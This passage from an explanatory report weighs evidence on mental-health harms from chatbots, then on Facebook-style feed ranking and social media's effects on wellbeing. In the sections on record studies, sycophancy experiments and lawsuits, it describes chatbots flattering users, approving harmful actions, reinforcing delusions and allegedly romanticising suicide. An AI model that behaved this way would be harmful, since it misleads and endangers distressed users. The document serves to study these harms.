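An effect of 1% is also nearly impossible to detect. A trial that randomly gave some people access to a chatbot and compared suicides over a year would need about 1.75 billion people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% change at the usual 5% significance level. By the same standard, detecting a 10% change would take about 18 million people in each group, and detecting a doubling would take about 260,000. National statistics cover enough people, but suicide rates move by more than 1% for many other reasons. So it could stay unknown for a long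 time whether chatbots raise or lower suicides, even if the effect amounts to hundreds of lives a year.

Researchers can learn more from outcomes that occur more often than suicide or are easier to link to a conversation, such as delusions that repeat what a chatbot wrote.

### Evidence from patient records

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He and two colleagues at Aarhus University later looked for such cases in the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients.

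According to Petrova (2026) in *AI and mental health*, the researchers searched more than ten million notes that staff had written about patients who received care in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings, which they got by asking ChatGPT how people misspell its name. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read each note independently and discussed any disagreements.

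They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the 126 patients. Delusions got worse in 11 cases. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or questions about self-injury. In five cases, a patient with an eating disorder used the chatbot to fixate on calories. Other patients had worsened mania or used a chatbot compulsively.

The Danish researchers found 38 patients out of 54,000, or 0.07%, whose notes over almost three years linked a chatbot to some worsening of their condition. OpenAI's weekly rate of possible psychosis or mania among its users is also 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence because the two figures count different things over different periods.

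The true number of harmed patients is probably much higher than 38, because the Danish patients' doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots and the terms used to search the notes left out most chatbots other than ChatGPT. Surveys in Germany, the UK and the US suggest that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for mental health, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*. If only a tenth of the Danish patients did so, that would be 5,400 people, and the notes would mention chatbots for about 2% of them.

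Some of the 38 might have got worse anyway. Aarhus University's *New research* stresses that the study doesn't show that chatbots directly caused the harm. Harmful cases became more frequent in the notes over time, but Østergaard thinks part of the rise came from staff becoming more aware of the technology.

The notes also contain some evidence of benefit. Thirty-two patients used chatbots to learn about their symptoms, for informal talk therapy or for company, and another 20 used them to organise practical tasks. These 52 patients can't be weighed directly against the 38 with possible harm, because help with a to-do list doesn't make up for a worsened delusion, and psychiatric staff are more likely to write down a problem than a pleasant chat.

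An American records study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, concentrated on psychosis. The researchers searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026 and found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. Three raters put them into groups:

- 28 had "AI psychosis", meaning that conversations with an AI seemed to contribute to their condition.
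- 17 had used AI with no apparent effect on it.
- 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with one.

People with psychosis can build delusions around a technology they have never talked to, so AI can appear in a delusion without having caused it.

Among the 28 patients with AI psychosis, the raters most often classed the AI as an "amplifier" (64%), meaning that it reinforced distorted ideas the patient already had. About 61% were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than in the other groups. This could mean that chatbots push some people into an illness they would otherwise have avoided. It could also be because psychosis often starts in early adulthood, when people are also likely to use chatbots a lot, and because someone falling ill for the first time has no diagnosis or treatment to hold the delusions back.

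Most of the Vanderbilt cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy, in May 2024. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o contributed to them. About 23 of the study's 40 months came after the release, so most cases would fall in that period even if they were spread evenly over time. Many more people were also using chatbots by the end of the study.

Doctors' notes rarely include what the chatbot wrote. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, points out that some patients tell their doctors they use a chatbot but not what they discuss with it. The review concludes that reports of AI-associated psychosis can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but can't establish that they do.

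Even when the full conversation is available, the distress in a single case can have several causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the main one. The chatbot would still have done harm if the patient would have recovered sooner without it, even though drugs started the episode.

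### An estimate from blog readers

Hospital records can't show how common the problem is among people who never see a psychiatrist. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, describes how he tried to find out through a reader survey that got 4,156 responses. He asked whether readers or anyone close to them, meaning family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends, had shown signs of AI psychosis. He didn't announce the topic beforehand, to avoid attracting people who knew of a case.

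About 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each reader had about 150 people in these groups, or 623,400 people altogether, which gives one case per 8,000 people. Since chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to one in 10,000.

To check the method, he also asked how many of the people close to each reader had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3% and 1.2%, close to the known rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. This supports the assumption of 150 people per reader, but not the accuracy of the diagnoses. Readers know whether a friend is called Michael, but they have to guess whether a friend's odd beliefs amount to psychosis and whether AI played any part. If 1% of readers wrongly said yes, they would account for more than half of the positive answers.

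Alexander could classify 66 of the cases from the readers' descriptions. Six didn't seem psychotic at all, and the other 60 divided as follows.

| History before the chatbot | State afterwards | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Existing psychotic illness | Psychotic | 19 |
| Other major risk factors, such as certain drugs | Signs of AI psychosis | 19 |
| No known risk factors | Odd beliefs, otherwise mostly normal | 16 |
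| No known risk factors | Fully psychotic | 6 |

Only the last group fits the popular picture of a healthy person driven mad by a chatbot. It makes up a tenth of the 60 cases, so Alexander's strict estimate, which counts only this group, is one in 100,000 people a year.

For a population of 800 million, these rates give 80,000 cases a year by the loose definition and 8,000 by the strict one. OpenAI counted 560,000 users with possible psychosis or mania in a single week, seven times the loose yearly figure. Both could be right, because Alexander counted cases that friends noticed and connected with AI, while OpenAI's count includes false alarms and people who were ill for unrelated reasons. The gap is consistent with chatbots causing only a small part of the illness that appears in their conversations, although friends surely miss some cases too.

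The strict estimate of 8,000 cases is small compared with the baseline. Suppose that 25 people in 100,000 would develop psychosis for the first time each year without chatbots. That would be 200,000 of the 800 million, so another 8,000 would be an increase of 4%. An increase of that size would be hard to see in hospital statistics, even though it would mean 8,000 more people with a serious illness.

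Alexander suggests that a chatbot can act like the other person in a *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which an isolated person adopts the delusion of the one person they live with. Other people would normally dismiss a strange idea or change the subject, but a chatbot may reflect it back slightly stronger, making the user more confident with each exchange. In a predisposed person, the excitement can then lead to lost sleep, which can trigger a manic episode.

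Doctors could test this theory. In *folie à deux*, separating the two people is usually enough to cure the one who adopted the other's delusion. If a chatbot is sustaining a delusion, taking the chatbot away should often help, whereas someone with an independent illness should stay ill. But patients who stop using a chatbot often start treatment at about the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

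### Experiments on sycophancy

Experiments can show causation because researchers randomly assign people to different chatbot replies. Researchers can't ethically try to make people psychotic, so the main experiments are about ordinary quarrels.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. Another 2,000 posts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that these posters had, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature, the models approved 47% of the time.

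The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This seems to mean percentage points, since the human baseline for the Reddit posts is 0% and nothing can be 51% higher than zero in relative terms. The baseline is 0% because the researchers used only posts that the community had judged against the poster, although some individual commenters may well have disagreed.

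They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. The table compares people who got sycophantic replies with those who got critical ones.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
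|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone (804 people) | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | 25% higher | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who got the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the sycophantic one. A warm tone made no significant difference to these effects. Participants trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but this made no significant difference to the effects either.

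Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. This fits Anthropic's finding that users often liked the conversations that put them at the greatest risk.

The effect was smallest in the live chat, which was closest to real use. The experiments also measured what people said they intended to do right after a single conversation, so they don't show whether anyone lost a friend.

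A more important limitation is that everyone in the experiments received a reply. The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so the critical chatbot may have made people more apologetic than they would have been on their own, while the sycophantic one left them roughly as they were. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply but found that people often took it as approval. A group that thought about the conflict for ten minutes without a chatbot would have shown how much of the difference was harm from flattery and how much was benefit from criticism.

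The human baseline is also disputed. In a critique quoted by Simanaitis Says (2026), the commentator Meng objects that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people behave in real life, where "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically." For example, someone who complains to a good friend about an ex will probably hear that the ex was awful. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect. They argue that the right baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play, since people want different things from an adviser and an editor.

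These experiments show that ordinary people judge themselves differently when a chatbot agrees with them than when it disagrees. This supports the idea that agreement could also strengthen a delusion, but a person with a fixed delusion may respond quite differently from someone who is unsure whether to apologise.

### Evidence of benefit

If chatbots help many distressed people a little, the benefit could outweigh severe harm to a few. But there is even less evidence that general-purpose chatbots help people than that they harm them.

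*The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* is a review of earlier reviews. It covers chatbots meant to improve the symptoms of mental illness, a category that includes older programs that follow a decision tree. A program with fixed rules is unlikely to help someone develop a theory over three weeks that the government is watching them. It also can't respond to an unusual problem, so its results are a poor guide to either the harms or the benefits of ChatGPT.

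Østergaard says he is "not impressed by the trials conducted so far". He thinks chatbots might help patients understand their illness, or even provide therapy, but he wants them tested in controlled trials as rigorous as those for any other treatment.

A chatbot's effect also depends on what help the person would otherwise have. A chatbot that is worse than a trained therapist could still help someone who has no therapist, but could do harm if it replaces one. A less agreeable chatbot isn't necessarily safer. Meng warns that reducing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathetic and drive away some people who would benefit from them.

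Companies are better placed than outside researchers to measure the effect of different replies. They could randomly assign users to two versions of a model and compare how often people later return in crisis or follow a link to a helpline. This would show whether one version is better than the other, but not whether either is better than no chatbot.

### Lawsuits over individual deaths

Families have taken the most severe cases to court. In February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI so that one judge in San Francisco could handle their common questions. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes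 the shared issue in its *Case Update* as whether GPT-4o is a defective product.

The original request for coordination covered eight of these cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful death claims among them, for the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Four of the five also allege that OpenAI broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

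By December 2026 the coordinated group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death after he expressed suicidal thoughts, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If the allegations are true, serious failures continued after OpenAI announced, about six months before his death, that an updated model gave far fewer poor replies.

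No trial has yet decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. The parties in the coordinated cases still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families reply that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects.

Another case, in federal court, concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled on its overlap with the state cases and did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

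These lawsuits may produce the best evidence so far about individual cases, because the parties can examine whole conversations and medical histories and question witnesses. But they can't show the net effect. Even if a court found that ChatGPT caused every death in the 33 lawsuits, ChatGPT might still have prevented more deaths among its other users. People who decided to live after talking to a chatbot have no reason to sue, and their families may never know. The lawsuits also don't set an upper limit on the harm, because many families will never read the conversations and some who do won't sue.

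### The eight state suits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated the suits and used the same counsel, and that long passages of the complaints are identical. The eight complaints are therefore not independent findings.

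The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide and violence. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. Other claims, such as those about the collection of children's data and AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, have little to do with distress.

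OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" but concedes that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the states' allegations may all predate it. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media has found that some of its protections don't work as intended.

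Because the states are suing under consumer protection laws, they could in principle win by proving that OpenAI misled people about safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. They could also settle. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The deal ended a trial over teenage addiction to social media and settled claims by nearly every state. A similar deal with OpenAI might change how ChatGPT responds to distressed users without a court deciding whether the chatbot had worsened their distress.

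## What recommendation systems did with simple models and billions of users

Chatbots reached a billion users only in 2026, but recommendation systems had served audiences of that size for years. A recommendation system chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting what the user will engage with. Facebook uses one to build a personal feed for each of its more than two billion users. The classic feed-ranking systems can't hold a conversation or write code, so they offer the longest test so far of whether a narrow system can do great harm through its reach.

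### How ranking works

Most large platforms rank posts in much the same way. Mosseri (2018), in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, describes Facebook's version as a stock of available posts, data about them, a set of predictions and a score for each post. Narayanan gives more detail in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). In outline, the system does four things:

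1. It collects the posts a user could see, and cuts them down to a few hundred if there are too many to score.
2. It predicts how likely the user is to like each post, comment on it, share it and so on.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the posts by score, with some adjustments, for example to stop one author from filling the feed.

A machine learning model predicts how a user will respond to a post based on how similar users responded to similar posts, without understanding what the post means. This takes a lot of data. Narayanan calculates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day leaves a record of over half a million videos in four years.

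People at the company choose the weights. Twitter, now X, published its weights in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes the same method of multiplying, adding and sorting.

Changing the weights can reorder a feed even if every prediction stays the same. Suppose the system has to choose between a friend's holiday photo and a post attacking a politician, with these invented probabilities.

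| | Friend's photo | Political attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a comment | 1% | 4% |
| Chance of a reshare | 0.1% | 1% |
| Score if each action earns 1 point | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Score if comments and reshares earn 30 points | 0.53 | 1.55 |

With equal weights, the photo scores twice as high as the attack. With the other weights, which resemble those Facebook adopted in 2018, the attack scores three times as high.

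### Facebook's 2018 change of weights

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the company would help people interact more with friends and family and spend less time passively watching videos. He said research showed this would be better for their wellbeing. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and Facebook feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

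The new system favoured posts that produced "meaningful social interactions". A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Further multipliers depended on how close the people were. In the example above, tripling the score of the friend's photo would just put it back on top.

Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that all five new emoji, including "love" and "haha", had the same weight, although the first article's headline suggests that Facebook singled out anger.

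Hagey and Horwitz report several complaints about the 2018 change:

- Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One about things white people are "guilty of saying" got 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race.
- A Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%.
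- Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on their opponents got the most engagement. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.
- Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

Some of these witnesses had an interest in blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party that has turned nasty presumably doesn't want all the blame. The finding about reshares is better evidence because Facebook's researchers could see what spread, but it doesn't show that readers became more hostile. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, and according to one internal memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful after the change.

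Facebook could change a weight for everyone at once, but it took years to deal with the problem. In April 2019, a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of reshares. In spring 2020, Facebook cut the boost for civic and health posts that it expected people to keep resharing, after tests showed that doing so reduced false content. Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the cut to other posts if it reduced engagement. In August 2021, more than three and a half years after the original change, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to comments and shares on political posts.

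The repairs may also have had side effects. According to Narayanan, Facebook cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 in 2020 but kept that of a comment high. If a comment still earned 30 points, the score of the political attack in the example would drop only from 1.55 to about 1.27. Narayanan suspects that the new weights favoured divisive posts in a different way, because such posts reliably attract comments.

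Facebook's staff noticed this fault within months, but the obvious correction conflicted with what the company wanted the system to do. People who expect early failures to stay correctable usually worry about a different problem, faults that nobody notices.

### Myanmar

The most serious accusation against a recommendation system concerns Myanmar. From August 2017 the country's security forces killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. The violence began before Facebook's 2018 change, so the new weights can't have caused it.

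In March 2018 the chair of a UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar said social media had played a "determining role", Time reported. The mission's final report that August, the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018), more cautiously called the role "significant". In passages quoted by Euronews (2018), it described Facebook as a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It called the company's response "slow and ineffective".

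The mission mainly blamed people. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) summarises the mission's account of decades of discrimination, hate speech from the military and other groups, and a civilian government that failed to deal with it. The mission's criticism of Facebook was largely about moderation, the detection and removal of posts that break the rules. Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report* reproduces a recommendation that platforms base their moderation on international human rights law.

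The mission didn't examine the ranking system. One of its members, Chris Sidoti, later said it had no information about how the algorithms worked. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) tried to fill this gap with interviews and leaked company documents. It concluded that Meta "substantially contributed" to the abuses and described three kinds of cause.

| Cause | Evidence in Amnesty's report |
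|---|---|
| People | Networks linked to the military and Buddhist nationalists flooded Facebook with anti-Rohingya posts, and used clickbait headlines and requests for shares to spread them. |
| Weak moderation | In mid-2014 Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar. A 2019 internal estimate was that the company acted on about 2% of hate speech on the platform. |
| Ranking | Activists posted stickers to counter hate speech, but noticed that Facebook counted them as engagement and showed the hateful posts to more people. In 2020, Facebook's automatic recommendations produced over 70% of the views of a video by U Wirathu, a leading anti-Rohingya figure. |

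Amnesty International also blames Facebook's 2016 decision to let publishers in Myanmar earn advertising money from articles that people read inside its app. Legitimate news outlets ran six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in 2015, two in 2017 and none in 2018, as clickbait and fake news sites replaced them.

The evidence about ranking is the weakest of the three. The 70% figure dates from three years after the violence. By then, about half of all video viewing on Facebook in Myanmar came from the same automatic recommendations, so Wirathu's video depended on them more than an average video did, but not enormously more. Some of the other documents aren't about Myanmar. One is a 2016 presentation about political groups in Germany, which attributed 64% of extremist group joins to Facebook's recommendations.

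This evidence doesn't show how many people would have seen the same posts in a chronological feed, or how much violence would have occurred if they had used one. The army could have carried out its campaign without Facebook, though Amnesty argues that the posts helped build public support for it. The link between posts and violence is closer in the Mandalay riot of July 2014, which broke out after a viral post falsely accused two Muslim men of rape. Even there, nobody has separated the effect of Facebook's ranking from the effect of people sharing the post.

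Myanmar is still an important case for the reach view because the harm was severe and the technology was ordinary. But Facebook's dominance of the country's news mattered more than its billions of users elsewhere. The company had also gained a Burmese-language audience long before it hired enough people who could read Burmese.

### Experiments on people's feeds

Experiments can isolate the effect of ranking, although only on milder outcomes. In the largest, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election. For three months, they showed some consenting Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first and left others with the usual ranking. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

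Guess and colleagues found that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarization didn't detectably change.

Other experiments in the same collaboration showed users fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources, and these didn't change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. The reshare result is awkward for critics of the 2018 change, because Facebook's own researchers had complained most about reshares.

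Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that these studies had addressed only half of the question, because turning off a ranked feed may not undo any changes it caused when people first used it. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks, without the company's help. Around 1,200 had been using the chronological feed and the rest the ranked one, so the experiment could test switches in both directions.

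The table shows how people who switched differed from those who stayed where they were, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
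| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All of the differences in the first column, and none in the second, are statistically significant. The second group was about three times as large, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the contrast. Switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people differ) in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events.

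The likely reason is that people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. X's algorithm showed 27% more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and 58% fewer from news organisations. Some users started following conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect, since their participants had probably used a ranked feed for years.

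It may not be the whole explanation. The minority of people who had chosen the chronological feed may respond differently to ranking, and X in 2023 differed from Facebook in 2020. A trial's dates can also affect its result. In simulations reported in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed usually reduced engagement but increased it in about a third of months.

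A conservative shift is evidence of influence, but whether it is a harm depends on one's politics. Affective polarization, or dislike of the opposing party, is closer to what most people would call a harm. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the ranking on or off had no significant effect on it.

A more targeted change did have an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, which made up about 11% of what participants saw. The feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the next week, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of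 them for others.

People who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. The estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People also felt less angry and sad while using a feed with fewer hostile posts, but this effect didn't appear in a survey after the experiment.

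These results conflict less than they seem to. Piccardi and colleagues showed that the content of a feed can affect hostility, but they didn't compare X's ranking with no ranking. They also found that hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts. X's system may therefore promote political posts in general without making the feed hostile enough to measurably affect people's feelings.

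*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, four of them designed to reduce polarization. It reports that polarization fell without a loss of engagement.

### What these experiments can miss

Suppose a person's hostility depends partly on whether their own feed uses ranking and partly on how many other people's feeds do:

hostility = a × (own feed ranked) + b × (share of all feeds ranked) + everything else

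An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people leaves the rest of society as it was, so it measures only how a person's own feed affects their hostility. Removing the ranking for everyone would add the effect of changing everyone else's feeds.

The Polish party shows how b could arise. If ranking leads a party to write harsher posts, those posts also reach people with chronological feeds, and perhaps newspaper readers who have no account. The treatment and control groups are both exposed to the harsher politics, so comparing them can't measure its effect. If a were 0 and b were 5 degrees on the warmth scale, even a perfect experiment would find no effect.

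*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that the algorithm still influences a chronological feed, because the feed contains posts that friends found through the algorithm and reshared, and draws on a list of accounts that the algorithm helped to build. Experiments of this size would also miss a severe harm to one user in 100,000, such as recruitment by a violent group.

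But these gaps don't justify assuming that the unmeasured harm is large. Nobody has measured b, and it could be negative. For example, X's algorithm shows 21% more posts from entertainment accounts, and a country may be calmer if people spend their evenings on entertainment rather than news. If we treat every null result as a sign that the real harm is collective, no experiment could count against the theory.

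Platforms could learn more by changing the weights for whole regions at different times and comparing the regions. Facebook limited the boost for reshares in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, before most others. It presumably chose them because they were at risk of violence, so simply comparing them with other countries would be misleading. Another option is an experiment in which people leave the platform. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced polarization. Those people also lost their groups, messages and news, so the result isn't specific to ranking. Their neighbours were also still on Facebook, unlike in a test that changes the weights for a whole region.

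### Narrow systems that predicted well

Recommendation systems support part of the reach view. One company's choice of weights affected what politicians and publishers wrote in several countries, even though the system couldn't understand the text. The system's reach was essential, because no party would rewrite its campaign to suit a website with 10,000 users. Harm of this kind can grow faster than the number of users, since a larger audience gives people more reason to produce whatever the system rewards. The formula for aggregate harm would underestimate this harm if the failure rate and severity were held fixed.

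"Narrow" describes these systems better than "weak". They were bad at predicting what individuals would like. Narayanan notes that people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. But they were good at finding posts that would appeal to many people and at matching obscure posts to a suitable audience, which no human editor could do for two billion readers.

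A more capable model wouldn't necessarily have reduced the harm. Facebook's system failed in 2018 because of the weights it used to rank posts, not because it mispredicted who would comment. A more accurate model with the same weights might have found divisive posts more reliably. An audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found that users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose for them. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced angry and partisan content, but it might also have strengthened echo chambers.

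Platforms differ in whether the capability of their recommendation systems brought them a mass audience. Twitter already had one when it introduced its ranked feed in 2016, and Facebook's early growth depended on people's friends using it. But TikTok made ranking the core of its product and grew because its recommendations were good, which fits the third view.

The largest gap in the argument from reach is evidence of how much harm the systems caused. The experiments found small effects or none on hostility. In Myanmar the harm was immense, but the share due to ranking is unknown. Neither source gives a severity that can be multiplied by two billion users, because Myanmar is the worst case and the null result from 2020 leaves it out.

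## Whether tiny average effects on billions of people matter

Researchers who study social media and wellbeing have argued for years about whether a product that makes each of a billion users very slightly unhappier does great harm or almost none. They have much better data than anyone has on chatbots. Several of the best studies put the average effect at less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Some researchers consider that too small to act on, while others see a public health problem.

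### Screens and potatoes

A large survey with hundreds of questions allows thousands of analyses, so a researcher who wants to can usually find one that makes screens look harmful. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski tried to avoid this problem by running a wide range of defensible analyses on three surveys, with 355,358 participants in total, and looking at all the results together.

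In *Improving Transparency*, her later account of the work, Orben reports that teenagers who used more digital technology had slightly lower wellbeing. But technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, which she calls "probably too small to warrant policy change". The researchers add in an Oxford Internet Institute announcement that knowing how long a teenager spends on devices would hardly help predict how the teenager feels.

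They also compared technology with other parts of teenagers' lives. According to Cosmos' *Teen screen use as harmful as eating potatoes*, bullying's link with poor wellbeing was 4.3 times as strong as technology's, and marijuana's was 2.7 times as strong. Regularly eating potatoes had about the same link as technology.

Commbox's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar comparison for girls in the UK and Ireland. Moving from a weak to a strong sense of belonging at school is associated with four times as large a gain in life satisfaction as moving from heavy to light social media use. If these correlations are causal, a government with limited money should probably start with bullying and belonging. But a harm can be much smaller than bullying and still be serious.

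The 0.4% figure also makes the effect look smaller than it is, because the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation. The correlation is about 0.06, so a teenager one SD above average in technology use is, on average, about 0.06 SD below average in wellbeing. Some of the experiments on social media found effects close to this size.

A more basic problem is that the share of variation measures how well technology use accounts for differences between people. If every teenager used social media for the same number of hours and became equally miserable as a result, social media use would explain none of the variation. Rose made the same point about a population in which everyone smokes. A low share therefore doesn't rule out a large total harm, but it isn't evidence of one either.

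### Heavy users, girls and whole groups

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge have long argued that social media damaged the mental health of a generation. The most recent full statement of this view is Haidt and Rausch's *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026). They present it as the case for the prosecution and encourage readers to read their critics too.

They object to figures like 0.4% mainly because averaging over all teenagers, all screens and all kinds of wellbeing can hide a strong effect on, say, depression among girls who spend all day on Instagram. They cite a review of 226 studies that found social media use had a correlation of only 0.01 with a broad measure of wellbeing, but 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. The broad measure included social wellbeing, which social media may improve. If it does, the broad measure is the better guide to the net effect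 but a poor guide to depression.

Haidt and Rausch also cite a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who spent less than one hour. For girls, the ratio was 2.65. About a quarter of the girls and a tenth of the boys were in the five-hour group.

These are still correlations. The psychologist Candice Odgers argues that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that heavier use predicts later depression in most recent high-quality studies that follow teenagers over time, though they accept that some studies find effects in both directions. Following people over time doesn't entirely settle the matter, because something else, such as trouble at home, could lead first to more scrolling and then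 to depression.

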